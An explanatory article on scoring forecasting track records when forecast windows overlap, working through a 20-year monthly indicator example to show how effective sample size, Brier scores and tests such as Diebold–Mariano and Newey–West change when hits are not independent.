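# Evaluating forecasting track records when hits overlap in time and few events are independent

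## How a forecasting record is scored and what counting hits assumes

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what later happened, in order to judge how far to trust the next one. Analysts usually count how often the forecasts came true and attach a margin of error. That margin is right only if each forecast is a separate test, and often it isn't. A recession indicator that stays on for the year before a recession can be credited with twelve monthly hits for a single downturn. The problem matters for indicators meant to warn of sudden gains in AI capability, because the record holds only a few separate jumps, however many months or benchmarks an analyst counts.

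### Forecasts, events and alarms

A forecast is a claim about the future that later observation can settle. Its horizon is how far ahead it extends, for example "within the next 12 months", and the event is the outcome being forecast, such as a recession, an earthquake or a jump in AI capability. The World Meteorological Organization's *Forecast Verification for the African Severe Weather Forecasting Demonstration Projects* (2014) requires a stated area, a stated time range and an exact definition of the event before scoring begins. "Heavy rain is likely soon" doesn't meet these requirements because it names no area, gives no specific time range and doesn't define "heavy".

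Some forecasts are probabilities, but many warning indicators are only on or off. An alarm is a period when the indicator is on.

Suppose an indicator gives one reading at the end of every month for 20 years. Each reading is a forecast of whether an event will occur within the next 12 months, so there are 240 forecasts. Four events occur, years apart, and none occurs in the year after the last reading. Each event falls within the horizon of the 12 readings before it, so 48 of the 240 readings are followed by an event within 12 months. That share, 20%, is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs regardless of what the indicator shows.

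The indicator is on for 60 months, in five blocks of 12. Three of the blocks fill the year before an event. The other two precede nothing, and the indicator is off throughout the year before the fourth event. Sorting the months by alarm and outcome gives a two-by-two table:

| | Event within 12 months | No event within 12 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator on | 36 (hits) | 24 (false alarms) | 60 |
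| Indicator off | 12 (misses) | 168 (correct negatives) | 180 |
| Total | 48 | 192 | 240 |

Meteorologists call this a contingency table, and machine learning researchers call it a confusion matrix. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (2026) compares the two fields' terminology.

### What the table measures

The hit rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of events that an alarm preceded. Counted by month, it is 36 out of 48, or 75%. Precision is the share of alarms that an event followed, which here is 36 out of 60 alarm months, or 60%. Neither number is much use alone, because an indicator that never switches off has a perfect hit rate, and one that switches on only when the evidence is overwhelming can have high precision while missing nearly every event.

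False alarms cause more confusion, because two different fractions go by almost the same name. Luen and Stark (2008), in *Testing earthquake predictions*, divide the number of false alarms by the number of alarms and call the result the false alarm rate. In the example that is 24 out of 60, or 40%. Weather forecasters generally call this fraction the false alarm *ratio*, and keep "false alarm rate" for the share of non-events that had an alarm, here 24 out of 192, or 12.5%. According to the WMO guide, people often mix the two up, and specialists do it too. A *Corrigendum* (2009) in the journal *Weather and Forecasting* was published partly to correct an earlier paper's use of "rate" for "ratio". The two fractions can differ widely, so a false-alarm figure means little without its denominator. In a made-up year of daily rain forecasts in JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international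 working group of meteorologists, 38 false alarms are 32% of the rain forecasts but only 15% of the dry days.

Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that were correct, is intuitive but easy to misread. The indicator is correct in 36 + 168 = 204 of 240 months, or 85%. An indicator that never came on would give no warnings but would still be correct in 192 months, or 80%.

The base rate also feeds into precision. Write h for the hit rate, f for the false-alarm rate among months with no event ahead, and b for the base rate. Precision is then

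hb / (hb + f(1 − b)).

With h = 0.75, f = 0.125 and b = 0.2, this gives the 60% in the table. If events were rarer, with b = 0.05, precision would drop to 24%, even though the indicator would be just as good at telling the two kinds of month apart. So two indicators may differ in precision solely because one predicts rarer events.

### Scoring probabilities

When a forecast is a probability, the standard measure is the Brier score, which a US Weather Bureau meteorologist proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no event it is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (The original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2.)

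Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to "play the system" by announcing something other than what they believed. The algebra shows why this one works. A forecaster who believes the probability is q but announces p expects a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the announcement, and it is zero when p = q. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score only by announcing the probability they believe, a property statisticians call strict propriety. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) applies the score to AI agents that forecast events from past dates.

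The leftover term, b(1 − b), is the expected score of someone with no skill who always announces the correct base rate b. It is 0.25 for coin tosses but 0.0475 for events with a 5% base rate, so a small Brier score may only reflect rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but has no skill on the coin tosses scores about 0.125. Another, who has no skill on the rare events but cuts the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15, does better, with about 0.1.

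In the running example, announcing 20% every month scores 0.16. Treating the indicator as certain, with 100% when it is on and 0% when it is off, scores 0.15, which is hardly better. Announcing 60% when it is on and 7% when it is off scores about 0.107. This is a real improvement, but those probabilities come from the same 20 years used to score them. The Brier skill score expresses such a gain as a fraction of the no-skill score, here about a third. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, warns on its verification pages that the skill score is unstable on small data sets and that rarer events need larger samples, and the sample size here depends on what one counts.

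### The margin of error and independence

Any such percentage comes from a limited stretch of history, and another 20 years would have given a different one. The standard error measures how much the percentage would typically vary from one such period to another. For a proportion p from n trials, the textbook formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed value. *Confidence Intervals and Hypothesis Tests (Statistical Inference)* (Jolliffe, 2009) applies this formula to hit rates. A forecast that caught 13 of 21 events has a hit rate of 62%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%.

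The n in the denominator assumes that the months' results are independent, meaning that learning one leaves the odds of the others unchanged. Each alarm month is marked 1 if an event follows and 0 if none does. If each month has probability p of a 1, the variance of a single mark is p(1 − p). The variance of the total is the sum of these variances plus twice the covariance of every pair of months, where covariance measures how far two results tend to move together. If the results are independent, every covariance is zero and the total has variance np(1 − p). Taking the square root and dividing by n gives the standard error of the proportion, √(p(1 − p)/n). *Appendix D Confidence Intervals*, in the documentation for the widely used verification software METplus, restricts such formula-based intervals to samples that are at least approximately independent.

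Suppose an analyst ignores the restriction. Precision is 60% over 60 alarm months, so the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/60), or 6.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 48% to 72%. To test the indicator against luck, the analyst compares 60% with the 20% that randomly chosen months would give. The standard error for that comparison uses the base rate and is √(0.2 × 0.8/60), or 5.2 points, so the 40-point gap gives a z-score (a distance in standard errors) of about 7.7. Under the formula's assumptions, randomly chosen months would do this well less than once in a hundred trillion tries.

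Counted by event, the same record is three events caught out of four and three alarms right out of five.

Both counts give a hit rate of 60%, as 36 out of 60 or three out of five, so the problem is only in the margin of error. The 60 alarm months form 1,770 pairs, and the formula sets the covariance of every pair to zero. But 330 of those pairs are months in the same block, where the results always agree because each block has either twelve hits or twelve false alarms. Statisticians express the lost information as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. Here it is far closer to five than to 60. Putting n = 5 into the textbook formula gives an impossible upper limit of 103%, so intervals for counts this small should be computed from the exact probabilities.

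If one of the three events the indicator caught had never happened, the twelve hits credited to it would all have been false alarms, and precision would have fallen from 60% to 40%. That is well outside the interval that was supposed to allow for chance, so the interval is too narrow.

### Where the dependence comes from

In the running example, the cause is overlapping windows, meaning forecast periods that share calendar time. The reading at the end of month 37 covers months 38 to 49, and the next covers months 39 to 50. The two windows share eleven months, so an event in month 49 decides the outcome of both readings and of the ten that follow. Overlap distorts the hit count most when the indicator also changes slowly. If the 60 alarm months had been scattered at random over the 20 years, a lucky guess in one month would not have carried over to the next. But when an indicator stays on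 for a year at a time, one lucky guess can produce twelve hits.

Daily weather warnings largely avoid this problem because their periods do not overlap, so the WMO guide does not need a rule for one storm that determines the outcome of twelve warnings. Under the guide, several reports of severe weather within one warning's area and period count as a single hit, which prevents a related form of double counting.

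A closer parallel is *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* by Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues (2026), who had daily data but only four growing seasons at one site. They argue that the number of seasons, sites and events sets the amount of independent information, regardless of how many overlapping windows there are. Of the eight events in their test year, two neural networks given only calendar information caught seven, and a simple baseline built on monthly averages caught six. That one-event difference is weak evidence for preferring a neural network.

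Results can also depend on one another when different questions share an outcome. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about American politics and the economy in 2025. Many of the answers depended on who won the presidential election, so a forecaster who guessed the winner correctly could look well informed on dozens of questions. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, treats every question as independent in its statistical tests and acknowledges that it may therefore overstate confidence in the differences between models. It cites the variety of its topics as a partial safeguard, but variety helps only to the extent that the topics don't share a common cause. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives each event equal total weight in its scoring, so that events with many questions do not dominate the average.

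Finally, the events themselves may cluster. Large earthquakes nearly always have aftershocks, and Luen and Stark show how well a forecaster can score using that fact alone. Whenever an earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more strikes anywhere, their rule predicts another at least as large within 21 days and 50 kilometres. On the worldwide catalogue for 2000 to 2004, the rule successfully predicted about 5% of earthquakes. They then shuffled the times of the earthquakes at random, keeping the predictions fixed, and the rule did as well in fewer than one shuffle in a thousand. That result is highly significant by the usual standard, even though the rule uses no knowledge of what sets off the first earthquake in a sequence. Shuffling had removed the clustering, so the test compared the rule's success on the real catalogue with its success on catalogues without aftershock sequences.

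## Overlapping forecast windows and effective sample size

Overlap is the easiest to measure of the kinds of dependence described so far, because the analyst creates it by choosing a horizon longer than the gap between readings and can calculate its size with simple arithmetic. In the running example, the 240 monthly forecasts provide about as much information about the base rate as 20 independent forecasts would.

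### How one event settles up to twelve forecasts

In the running example, the event in month 49 makes the outcome "yes" for readings 37 to 48. In general, with monthly readings and a horizon of h months, an event in month m makes the outcome "yes" for readings m − h to m − 1.

An event adds fewer positive outcomes if another event is close by. Suppose one event occurs in month 49 and a second in month 52. The second falls within the windows of forecasts 40 to 51, but forecasts 40 to 48 already have the outcome "yes", so it adds only three more. The two events together produce 15 positive outcomes instead of 24. A "no" requires twelve months without an event, and neighbouring forecasts share eleven of those months, so "no" outcomes are not independent either.

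The amount of sharing fixes the correlation. Suppose for a moment that each outcome is the number of events in the window, and that the months are independent, each contributing a variance v. An outcome is then a sum of h monthly counts, with variance hv. Two windows that start k months apart have h − k months in common, and only those months contribute to the covariance, which is (h − k)v. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the autocorrelation at lag k, the correlation between results k steps apart:

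ρₖ = (h − k)/h = 1 − k/h.

With h = 12, this correlation is 0.92 for adjacent months, 0.5 for readings six months apart, and zero from twelve months on. It falls in a straight line as the gap grows, so the pattern is often called triangular. Yes-or-no outcomes follow it closely when events are rare. At the example's base rate of 20%, the exact values are 0.91 for adjacent months and 0.47 at six months.

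### The variance of a mean of correlated results

The textbook standard error sets the covariance of every pair of results to zero, and the autocorrelations supply the missing values. Among n results that each have variance σ², there are n − k pairs at lag k, and each pair has covariance σ²ρₖ. Counting each pair twice, adding the n individual variances and dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

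Var(mean) = (σ²/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n)ρₖ],

where the sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1. If the correlation dies out long before lag n, the weights 1 − k/n are close to 1 wherever they matter, and analysts usually drop them.

With the weights dropped, setting this variance equal to σ²/n_eff gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)).

For the triangular pattern, the autocorrelations add up to (h − 1)/2, so the denominator is 1 + (h − 1) = h and n_eff = n/h. The 240 forecasts in the running example therefore have an effective sample size of 240/12 = 20. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025), written for simulations of fluid flow, keeps the weights, which gives 20.3.

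The standard error of the 20% base rate is 2.6 percentage points if the analyst counts 240 observations, and 8.9 points if the analyst counts 20. The second is √12, or about 3.5, times as large.

A cruder method gives the same count. An analyst can keep one reading a year and discard the rest, which leaves 20 windows that don't overlap. The analyst can use any of the twelve calendar months, and in the running example all twelve give the same table: three hits, two false alarms, one miss and 14 correct negatives. Each count in the previous section's monthly table is twelve times the count here.

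Reading the indicator more often doesn't increase the effective sample size either. Daily readings would give about 7,300 forecasts with a horizon of 365 steps, and 7,300/365 is still 20.

The figure of 20 depends on the months being independent. If dangerous periods last for several years, as they may with financial crises, outcomes more than 12 months apart are still correlated and the effective sample size is below 20.

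### A shortcut that needs one autocorrelation

Many analysts estimate only the lag-1 autocorrelation, r, and assume that the later ones shrink geometrically, as r², r³ and so on. Results behave this way in a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), where each value is r times the previous one plus fresh noise. The geometric series adds up to r/(1 − r), which turns the general formula into

n_eff = n(1 − r)/(1 + r).

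With n = 240 and r = 0.9, this gives 12.6.

The shortcut works better for weather, where correlation fades gradually, than for overlapping windows. For the triangular pattern, r is 11/12 and the shortcut gives 240/23, or about 10, which is half the correct value. The result is too low because the shortcut assumes the geometric pattern, which still has a correlation of 0.35 at lag 12, when the two windows no longer share a month.

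*Long-Range Distillation* (2025), on machine-learning models for long-range weather forecasting, uses the shortcut to compare models. At each point on the map, it calculates the difference between two models' scores for every start date, estimates r from that series of differences, and reduces the sample size accordingly. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) had only 61 forecasts, started six days apart. At a lead time of 35 days, the errors of successive forecasts had an autocorrelation of 0.08, so the shortcut gives an effective sample size of about 52.

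Each of these 35-day forecasts predicts the state of the atmosphere on a single date, and successive forecasts have different dates, even though two started six days apart cover 29 of the same days. If the forecasts instead predicted whether a storm would occur "within the next 35 days", one storm could determine the outcomes of six in a row.

### Testing whether an indicator and an outcome go together

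The count of 20 applies to the average outcome. Someone testing a warning indicator usually wants to know whether the indicator and the outcome move together more than luck would explain. The correlation between the two series measures this, but it has a different effective sample size.

The reason takes only a few lines. Rescale both series to have mean zero and variance one, and call them x and y. Their sample correlation is then roughly the average of the products xy. If the two series are unrelated, the covariance between one month's product and the product k months later is the autocorrelation of x at lag k times the autocorrelation of y at lag k. Putting this into the general formula gives

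n_eff = n / (1 + 2 Σ ρₓ,ₖ ρᵧ,ₖ).

*Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) traces the idea of an effective sample size to the statistician M. S. Bartlett in 1935. Bartlett's version covered two AR(1) series, and *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* credits Quenouille with later extending it to any pattern of autocorrelation. *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* still uses the AR(1) version, which gives an effective sample size of n(1 − r₁r₂)/(1 + r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the lag-1 autocorrelations of the two series.

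In the running example, the indicator stays on for twelve months at a time, so its autocorrelation is roughly triangular too. The products are (1 − k/12)², the denominator is 8.03, and n_eff is about 30.

The extra ten observations come from averaging over the twelve months an analyst could choose for a yearly reading, which removes some luck. Suppose an alarm begins six months too early, so that half of it falls in the year before the event. An analyst who keeps one reading a year counts this alarm as a complete success or a complete failure, depending on the month they chose, while the monthly count gives it half credit. The product rule quantifies the gain from this averaging.

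In the example, the correlation between indicator and outcome, each coded as 1 or 0, is 0.58. For unrelated series, the standard error of a correlation is about 1/√n, so this correlation is 8.9 standard errors from zero with n = 240 and 3.2 with n = 30.

The product rule also shows how much slow-moving indicators can reduce the effective sample size. If an indicator changed at random every month, its autocorrelations would all be zero, so the products would be zero too, and the effective sample size would be the full 240 months, however much the outcomes overlapped. If both series had lag-1 autocorrelations of 0.99, the effective sample size over the same period would be about 2.4. *Pitfalls of Climate Network Construction* (2022) describes such a pair of series as essentially a single observation, from which no correlation can be estimated.

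So one record has several effective sample sizes, and the right one depends on what the analyst wants to estimate:

| Quantity | Rows in the data | How the rows depend on each other | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association with an indicator that changes at random each month | 240 | Products of autocorrelations are zero | 240 |
| Association with an indicator that moves in 12-month blocks | 240 | Product of two triangular patterns | About 30 |
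| Base rate | 240 | Triangular | 20 |
| Precision | 60 alarm months | Full agreement within each alarm | 5 |
| Hit rate | 48 months before an event | Full agreement before each event | 4 |

The term has other meanings too. Gahtan and Bronstein (2025), in *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks*, call it "not uniquely defined in general". They study how well neural networks learn from a single long series, and their mathematical guarantee requires training examples far enough apart to be nearly independent. For a series of about 18,000 examples with r = 0.8, that requires a gap of 77 steps, which leaves roughly 230 usable examples. The AR(1) formula gives 2,000 for the same series. Both figures can be valid because the smaller one supports a worst-case guarantee about learning, while the larger one describes how much an average varies.

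### Dependence in the scores

When the statistic is an average score, such as the Brier score, the relevant autocorrelation is that of the scores, which can be quite different from that of the outcomes. Jarman and Smith (2018), in *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand*, demonstrated this with artificial systems whose behaviour they knew exactly. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome.

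One of their systems was an AR(1) series with an autocorrelation of 0.9. A forecaster who knows the rule and predicts one step ahead misses only the new noise, which is independent from step to step. The scores of these forecasts therefore had an autocorrelation of about zero and needed no correction. Another system, the logistic map, produces values with no autocorrelation, but the forecast scores had an autocorrelation of 0.52 because easy and hard forecasts came in runs. In both cases, checking the outcomes for serial dependence would have misled an analyst.

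This work built on a study by Wilks (2010) of probability forecasts for yes-or-no events such as rain. As Jarman and Smith describe it, Wilks generated artificial series of forecasts and outcomes from a statistical model and measured how much the average Brier score varied between series. Wilks then compared this with the theoretical variation for independent forecasts and used the ratio to correct the sample size. Uncorrected confidence intervals were too narrow, especially for more accurate forecasts and rarer events. The problem affected the Brier score more than the Brier skill score, so the two need different corrections even for the same set of forecasts.

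Accuracy can make the problem worse because very accurate forecasts of a slowly changing event must themselves change slowly, so their successes and failures can come in runs. This effect is surprising and seems to conflict with the AR(1) example, where a perfect forecaster had no problem. Jarman and Smith found the same thing in a simplified model of a convecting fluid. The scores of the better forecasting method had an autocorrelation of about 0.5, against 0.31 for the worse one, and only the better method needed a correction. There seems to be no safe rule for inferring a forecast's effective sample size from its quality.

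An analyst can estimate the effective sample size directly by cutting the series of scores into runs of equal length, averaging each run, and measuring how much the averages vary, then repeating the process with the scores shuffled. In one example with eight runs of 16 scores, the averages had a variance of 0.15 in the original order and 0.05 after shuffling. This threefold difference means that each run of 16 scores was worth about five independent ones. The method doesn't require a formula for the autocorrelation, but it needs enough scores to divide into runs, so it doesn't work for very small samples.

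In *Asymptotic variance of Brier (skill) score in the presence of serial correlation*, Lahiri and Yang (2016) derived variances for the Brier score and Brier skill score that allow for weak serial correlation. Applying these variances to macroeconomic forecasts, they found that the conventional variances failed to capture how much the scores vary.

Weather forecasters now apply such corrections routinely. *GraphCast* (2022), which introduced a machine-learning weather model, compared its errors with those of HRES, a leading conventional model, on 730 start times in 2018, two a day. The comparison used an autoregressive model with two lags, which the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had judged adequate for this purpose. The effective sample size ranged from 16 to 501 depending on the variable, altitude and lead time, so no single figure could describe all the comparisons.

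*Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) used the same approach on 244 start times, 61 in each of four months, and treated the months as independent. Its effective sample sizes ranged from 90 to 215. Both papers use k for the correction factor, but in the Brazilian evaluation k multiplies the variance, giving an effective sample size of n/k, while in the original paper it multiplies the standard error, giving n/k².

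### Repeating an unchanged forecast every day

A forecaster who believes that an event has a 30% chance of happening before the end of the year might publish that figure every day for 100 days. On the last day the event either has or hasn't happened, and all 100 forecasts get the same Brier score, 0.49 or 0.09. The correlation between any two of them is 1. With the weights kept in, the denominator is 1 + (n − 1) = n, and the effective sample size is exactly one. (Without the weights the formula gives about half an observation, which makes no sense. Dropping them is safe only when the correlation fades.)

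Counting those days as separate tests would make the standard error ten times too small. Updating the forecast daily doesn't solve this, because the scores still all depend on one outcome, even if they differ from day to day. If the forecaster moved from 30% to 80% in the last month and the event happened, the record is evidence of one good revision.

With rolling windows, repeating a forecast adds some information because the outcome sometimes changes. Someone who announces 20% every month in the running example scores 0.04 when no event follows and 0.64 when one does. The scores vary only with the outcomes, so they have the same triangular autocorrelation and an effective sample size of 20. The standard error of the average score is 0.054, whereas treating the months as independent would give 0.015.

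Jarman and Smith also scored a forecaster who issued the long-run distribution at every step of their AR(1) series. Well-informed forecasts of the same series had uncorrelated scores, but the unchanging forecast's scores had an autocorrelation of 0.81. By the AR(1) formula, 1,000 such scores are worth about 105 independent ones. An unchanging forecast leaves all of the outcome's persistence in the errors, so a comparison between an active forecaster and a fixed base rate can't simply use the effective sample size of either one. It is better to take the difference between the two scores at each date and estimate the autocorrelation of the differences.

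### The dispute over long-horizon stock returns

Financial economists have the most experience with overlapping windows. They have long asked whether share prices that are low relative to earnings or dividends predict high returns over the following years. The evidence is weak for month-to-month prediction and looks much stronger at horizons of five or ten years, partly because the windows overlap.

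Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2019), in *Long-Horizon Predictability*, calculated how much information overlapping returns add. Fifty years of data contain ten separate five-year periods, or about 600 overlapping ones if a new period starts each month. Their predictor was modelled on a popular ratio of share prices to ten-year average earnings, whose monthly autocorrelation is about 0.99. Using the overlapping periods raised the effective number of observations from 10 to 12. At a ten-year horizon, the number rose from 5 to 7.

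Bartlett's product rule reproduces these figures. The returns have a triangular autocorrelation with h = 60, and the predictor's autocorrelation at lag k is 0.991^k. The products of the two sum to 24.7, so the effective sample size is 600/(1 + 2 × 24.7), or 11.9. The gain is smaller than the gain from 20 to 30 in the running example because this predictor changes little within a five-year window.

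Boudoukh and colleagues also reanalysed a well-known chart of ten-year returns by the economist Robert Shiller. Shiller had updated it with 17 more years of data and counted 17 new points. Because neighbouring points share nine of their ten years, Boudoukh and colleagues counted only two new independent points. Using only non-overlapping periods, they found that the correlation between the valuation ratio and later returns was 0.26 (standard error 0.35) for eight five-year periods since 1968 and 0.38 (standard error 0.29) for twelve ten-year periods since 1883. Removing the most extreme point reduced the first correlation to 0.04 and the second to 0.28.

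On the long data set, the usual adjustment for overlap still gave t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) of 3.5 to 4.9 at the longer horizons. With standard errors calculated from theory, they fell to around 2. In simulations with no predictability, estimates as large as the real ones occurred about 10% of the time. These results are compatible with some real predictability, but the evidence for it is far weaker than the original t-statistics implied.

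Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, showed that overlap and a persistent predictor produce, by chance, a result that holds at many horizons and grows stronger as the horizon lengthens. Some researchers found this pattern persuasive. But with no predictability, the estimated effect and the R² (the share of variation that the predictor accounts for) both grow roughly in proportion to the horizon. The R² between two unrelated series averages roughly 1/n_eff. Over 600 months, that is about 0.2% at a one-month horizon, where the returns don't overlap, 2% at one year and 8% at five years. Results at different horizons are also far from independent, since a sample that shows a strong effect by luck at three years is likely to show one at five.

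Overlap can distort the estimate itself as well as its margin of error. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, derived the bias, or average error, of the estimated effect in small samples. The bias arises because the predictor contains the share price, so an unexpected jump in returns also moves the predictor. They found that using overlapping data, which might give 600 rows instead of ten, made the bias slightly worse at every horizon longer than one month, by up to about 20% in the cases they plotted. At long horizons the bias grows with the ratio of the horizon to the length of the record, which measuring more often does not change. A widely cited set of estimates for American shares from 1947 to 2009 rose steeply with the horizon but became small after correction for the bias.

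An indicator that warns of an event "within the next few years" is much like these valuation ratios. It moves slowly, its forecast horizon covers a large fraction of the record, and an analyst can produce any number of rows by sampling it more often.

### Where the formula breaks

The autocorrelations used so far have mostly come from theory or from long series. Estimates from a short record tend to be too low. They are calculated from each value's distance from the sample mean, and those distances must add up to zero. In a short record, a long run above the mean must therefore be offset by values below it elsewhere, which makes the series look less persistent than it is.

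For an AR(1) series, the estimate of r has a bias of about −(1 + 3r)/n, a result that Boudoukh and colleagues (2020) trace to work by Kendall and by Marriott and Pope in 1954. If the true r is 0.9 and the record is 60 months long, the typical estimate is about 0.84. With that estimate, the shortcut gives an effective sample size of 5.3, when the correct figure is 3.2. The shortcut therefore corrects too little in short records, where the analyst most needs the correction.

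The running example has the same problem. If no event falls near either end of the record, the autocorrelation calculated from the 240 outcomes is 0.37 at six months, compared with 0.5 in the triangular pattern, and is negative at eleven months. Summing the first eleven estimates gives an effective sample size of 26 instead of 20.

Including more lags makes the estimate of n_eff worse, and including all of them makes it useless. The deviations from the sample mean add up to zero, so the square of their sum is also zero. That square equals the sum of the squared deviations plus twice the sum of all the cross-products. With the usual autocorrelation estimator, 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …) is therefore exactly zero for any data, which makes n_eff infinite. Analysts have to cut the sum off at some lag, and their estimate of n_eff depends on which lag they choose.

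Product-rule calculations can fail in the same way. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* notes that the estimated variance of a correlation is sometimes negative. The commonly recommended remedy is to replace it with 1/n, the value for data with no autocorrelation, but this again treats every month as independent. *Long-Range Distillation* forces n_eff to lie between 2 and n, which prevents impossible values but does not improve the estimate of r.

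When forecast windows overlap, analysts can avoid part of the bias in estimated autocorrelations. They know the forecast horizon, so they don't need to estimate the triangular pattern of autocorrelation that the overlap creates. They only need to estimate any additional dependence, such as an indicator's own persistence or a tendency for events to cluster. Robust standard errors, the usual tool for this, also rely on estimated autocorrelations and are affected by the same bias.

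Even when the autocorrelations are exactly right, only windows that contain an event help estimate the hit rate. In the running example, four of the 20 independent windows contain an event, and the indicator caught three of those four events. The other 16 windows help estimate only the false-alarm rate.

If the record continued for another 20 years with no events and no alarms, the effective sample size would double to 40 for the base rate and to about 60 for association. The hit rate would still be three out of four, with the same uncertainty.

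The association test depends on the same few events. If one of the three events that the indicator caught had never happened, the correlation would have been 0.40 instead of 0.58, and 2.2 standard errors from zero instead of 3.2. A standard error is a good guide when a result is the sum of many small contributions, but here adding or removing one event moves the result by about one standard error. With four events, the hit rate can take only five values: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

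## Standard errors and significance tests for dependent forecasts

Economists have developed several ways to correct standard errors and significance tests for overlap, most of which estimate the dependence from the record itself.

In the running example, one forecaster follows the indicator, announcing 60% when it is on and 7% when it is off. Another announces 20% every month. Their Brier scores were about 0.107 and 0.160, so the first leads by 0.053. Suppose that the five alarms and the missed year before the fourth event form six blocks of twelve months, with 24 quiet months before the first block, between each pair of neighboring blocks, and after the last.

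### Comparing two forecasters

The usual test for such a comparison comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano. The analyst chooses a loss, meaning any measure of how bad a forecast was, and subtracts one forecaster's loss from the other's at each date t:

dₜ = L₁,ₜ − L₂,ₜ.

The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the expected difference is zero. The statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

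DM = d̄ / √(ω²/n).

Here ω² is the long-run variance, which is the variance of a single difference plus twice the sum of its autocovariances at every lag. If the record is long and there is no true difference in accuracy, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a test at the 5% level rejects equal accuracy when DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The test doesn't require knowing how either forecaster works, but it assumes that the expected difference is stable over time and that the correlation between differences fades quickly as the lag grows.

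In the example, someone who follows the indicator gains 0.48 in each month with a hit and 0.035 in each quiet month, but loses 0.32 in each month with a false alarm and 0.22 in each missed month. These differences have a standard deviation of 0.213. An analyst who treats the months as independent gets a standard error of 0.213/√240 = 0.0137 and a DM statistic of 3.9, which would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tries.

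### Keeping only non-overlapping forecasts

The simplest correction is to keep one reading a year, as in the previous section. That leaves 20 differences with the same average and an ordinary standard error of 0.049. The statistic drops to 1.1, below the 2.09 that a t-test on 20 observations requires.

Keeping one reading a year avoids having to estimate the autocorrelation, but when alarms are badly timed the hit rate depends on the starting month. Suppose the three successful alarms had each started and ended four months earlier. An analyst using this method would then find three of the five alarms right from eight of the twelve starting months, and none right from the other four. The monthly count gives 40%, the average of the twelve hit rates. An analyst who tries all twelve starting months and publishes the best result has in effect run twelve tests.

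A method by Rustam Ibragimov and Ulrich Müller avoids discarding data. The analyst cuts the record into a few long blocks, averages all the differences within each block, and runs an ordinary t-test on the averages. The blocks must be much longer than the horizon, so that neighbouring averages are nearly independent. With fewer blocks, the t-statistic must be larger to reach significance. The 5% critical value is 2.78 with five blocks and 12.7 with two.

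### Estimating the long-run variance

The alternative is to keep every forecast and estimate ω². *Risk Premia, Market Efficiency and the Exchange Rate* explains that when forecasts overlap, an ordinary regression still gives consistent estimates of the coefficients, which approach the true values as the record grows, but that its standard errors are wrong no matter how long the record is.

Hansen and Hodrick (1980), in *Forward Exchange Rates as Optimal Predictors of Future Spot Rates*, dealt with this problem in currency markets. With a horizon of h steps, the errors of an efficient forecast are correlated only up to lag h − 1, so the analyst adds up the autocovariances to that point:

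ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁).

Each γⱼ is the average product of two deviations from the mean that are j steps apart, and γ₀ is the ordinary variance. In the example, the eleven autocovariances make ω² about 11.9 times γ₀, which raises the standard error to 0.047 and lowers DM to 1.1, almost the same as with one reading a year.

The estimated autocovariances are noisy, and their sum in this formula can be negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated how often that happens. At a horizon of six steps, the estimated variance was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with eight. A standard error can't be calculated from a negative variance. Diebold and Mariano suggested treating such a variance as zero and automatically rejecting the null. In the simulations,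 that rule made tests at the 10% level reject a true null almost half the time in the worst cases.

Even a positive estimate can be misleading. Hodrick's simulations in *Dividend Yields and Expected Stock Returns* showed that the Hansen–Hodrick method was biased at long horizons. One alternative, which derived the variance from the null hypothesis, did better. An analyst of overlapping windows can similarly use the known triangular pattern.

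Whitney Newey and Kenneth West solved the problem of negative variances in 1987 by giving distant lags less weight:

ω² = γ₀ + 2 Σ (1 − j/M)γⱼ,

where j runs from 1 to M − 1. M is the bandwidth, which sets how far back the estimate looks. With these weights the estimate can't be negative, but they also shrink autocovariances that are real. For the triangular pattern with h = 12, a bandwidth of 12 gives 8.03 times γ₀ instead of 12 times, so the standard error is 18% too small even if the analyst knows every autocovariance exactly.

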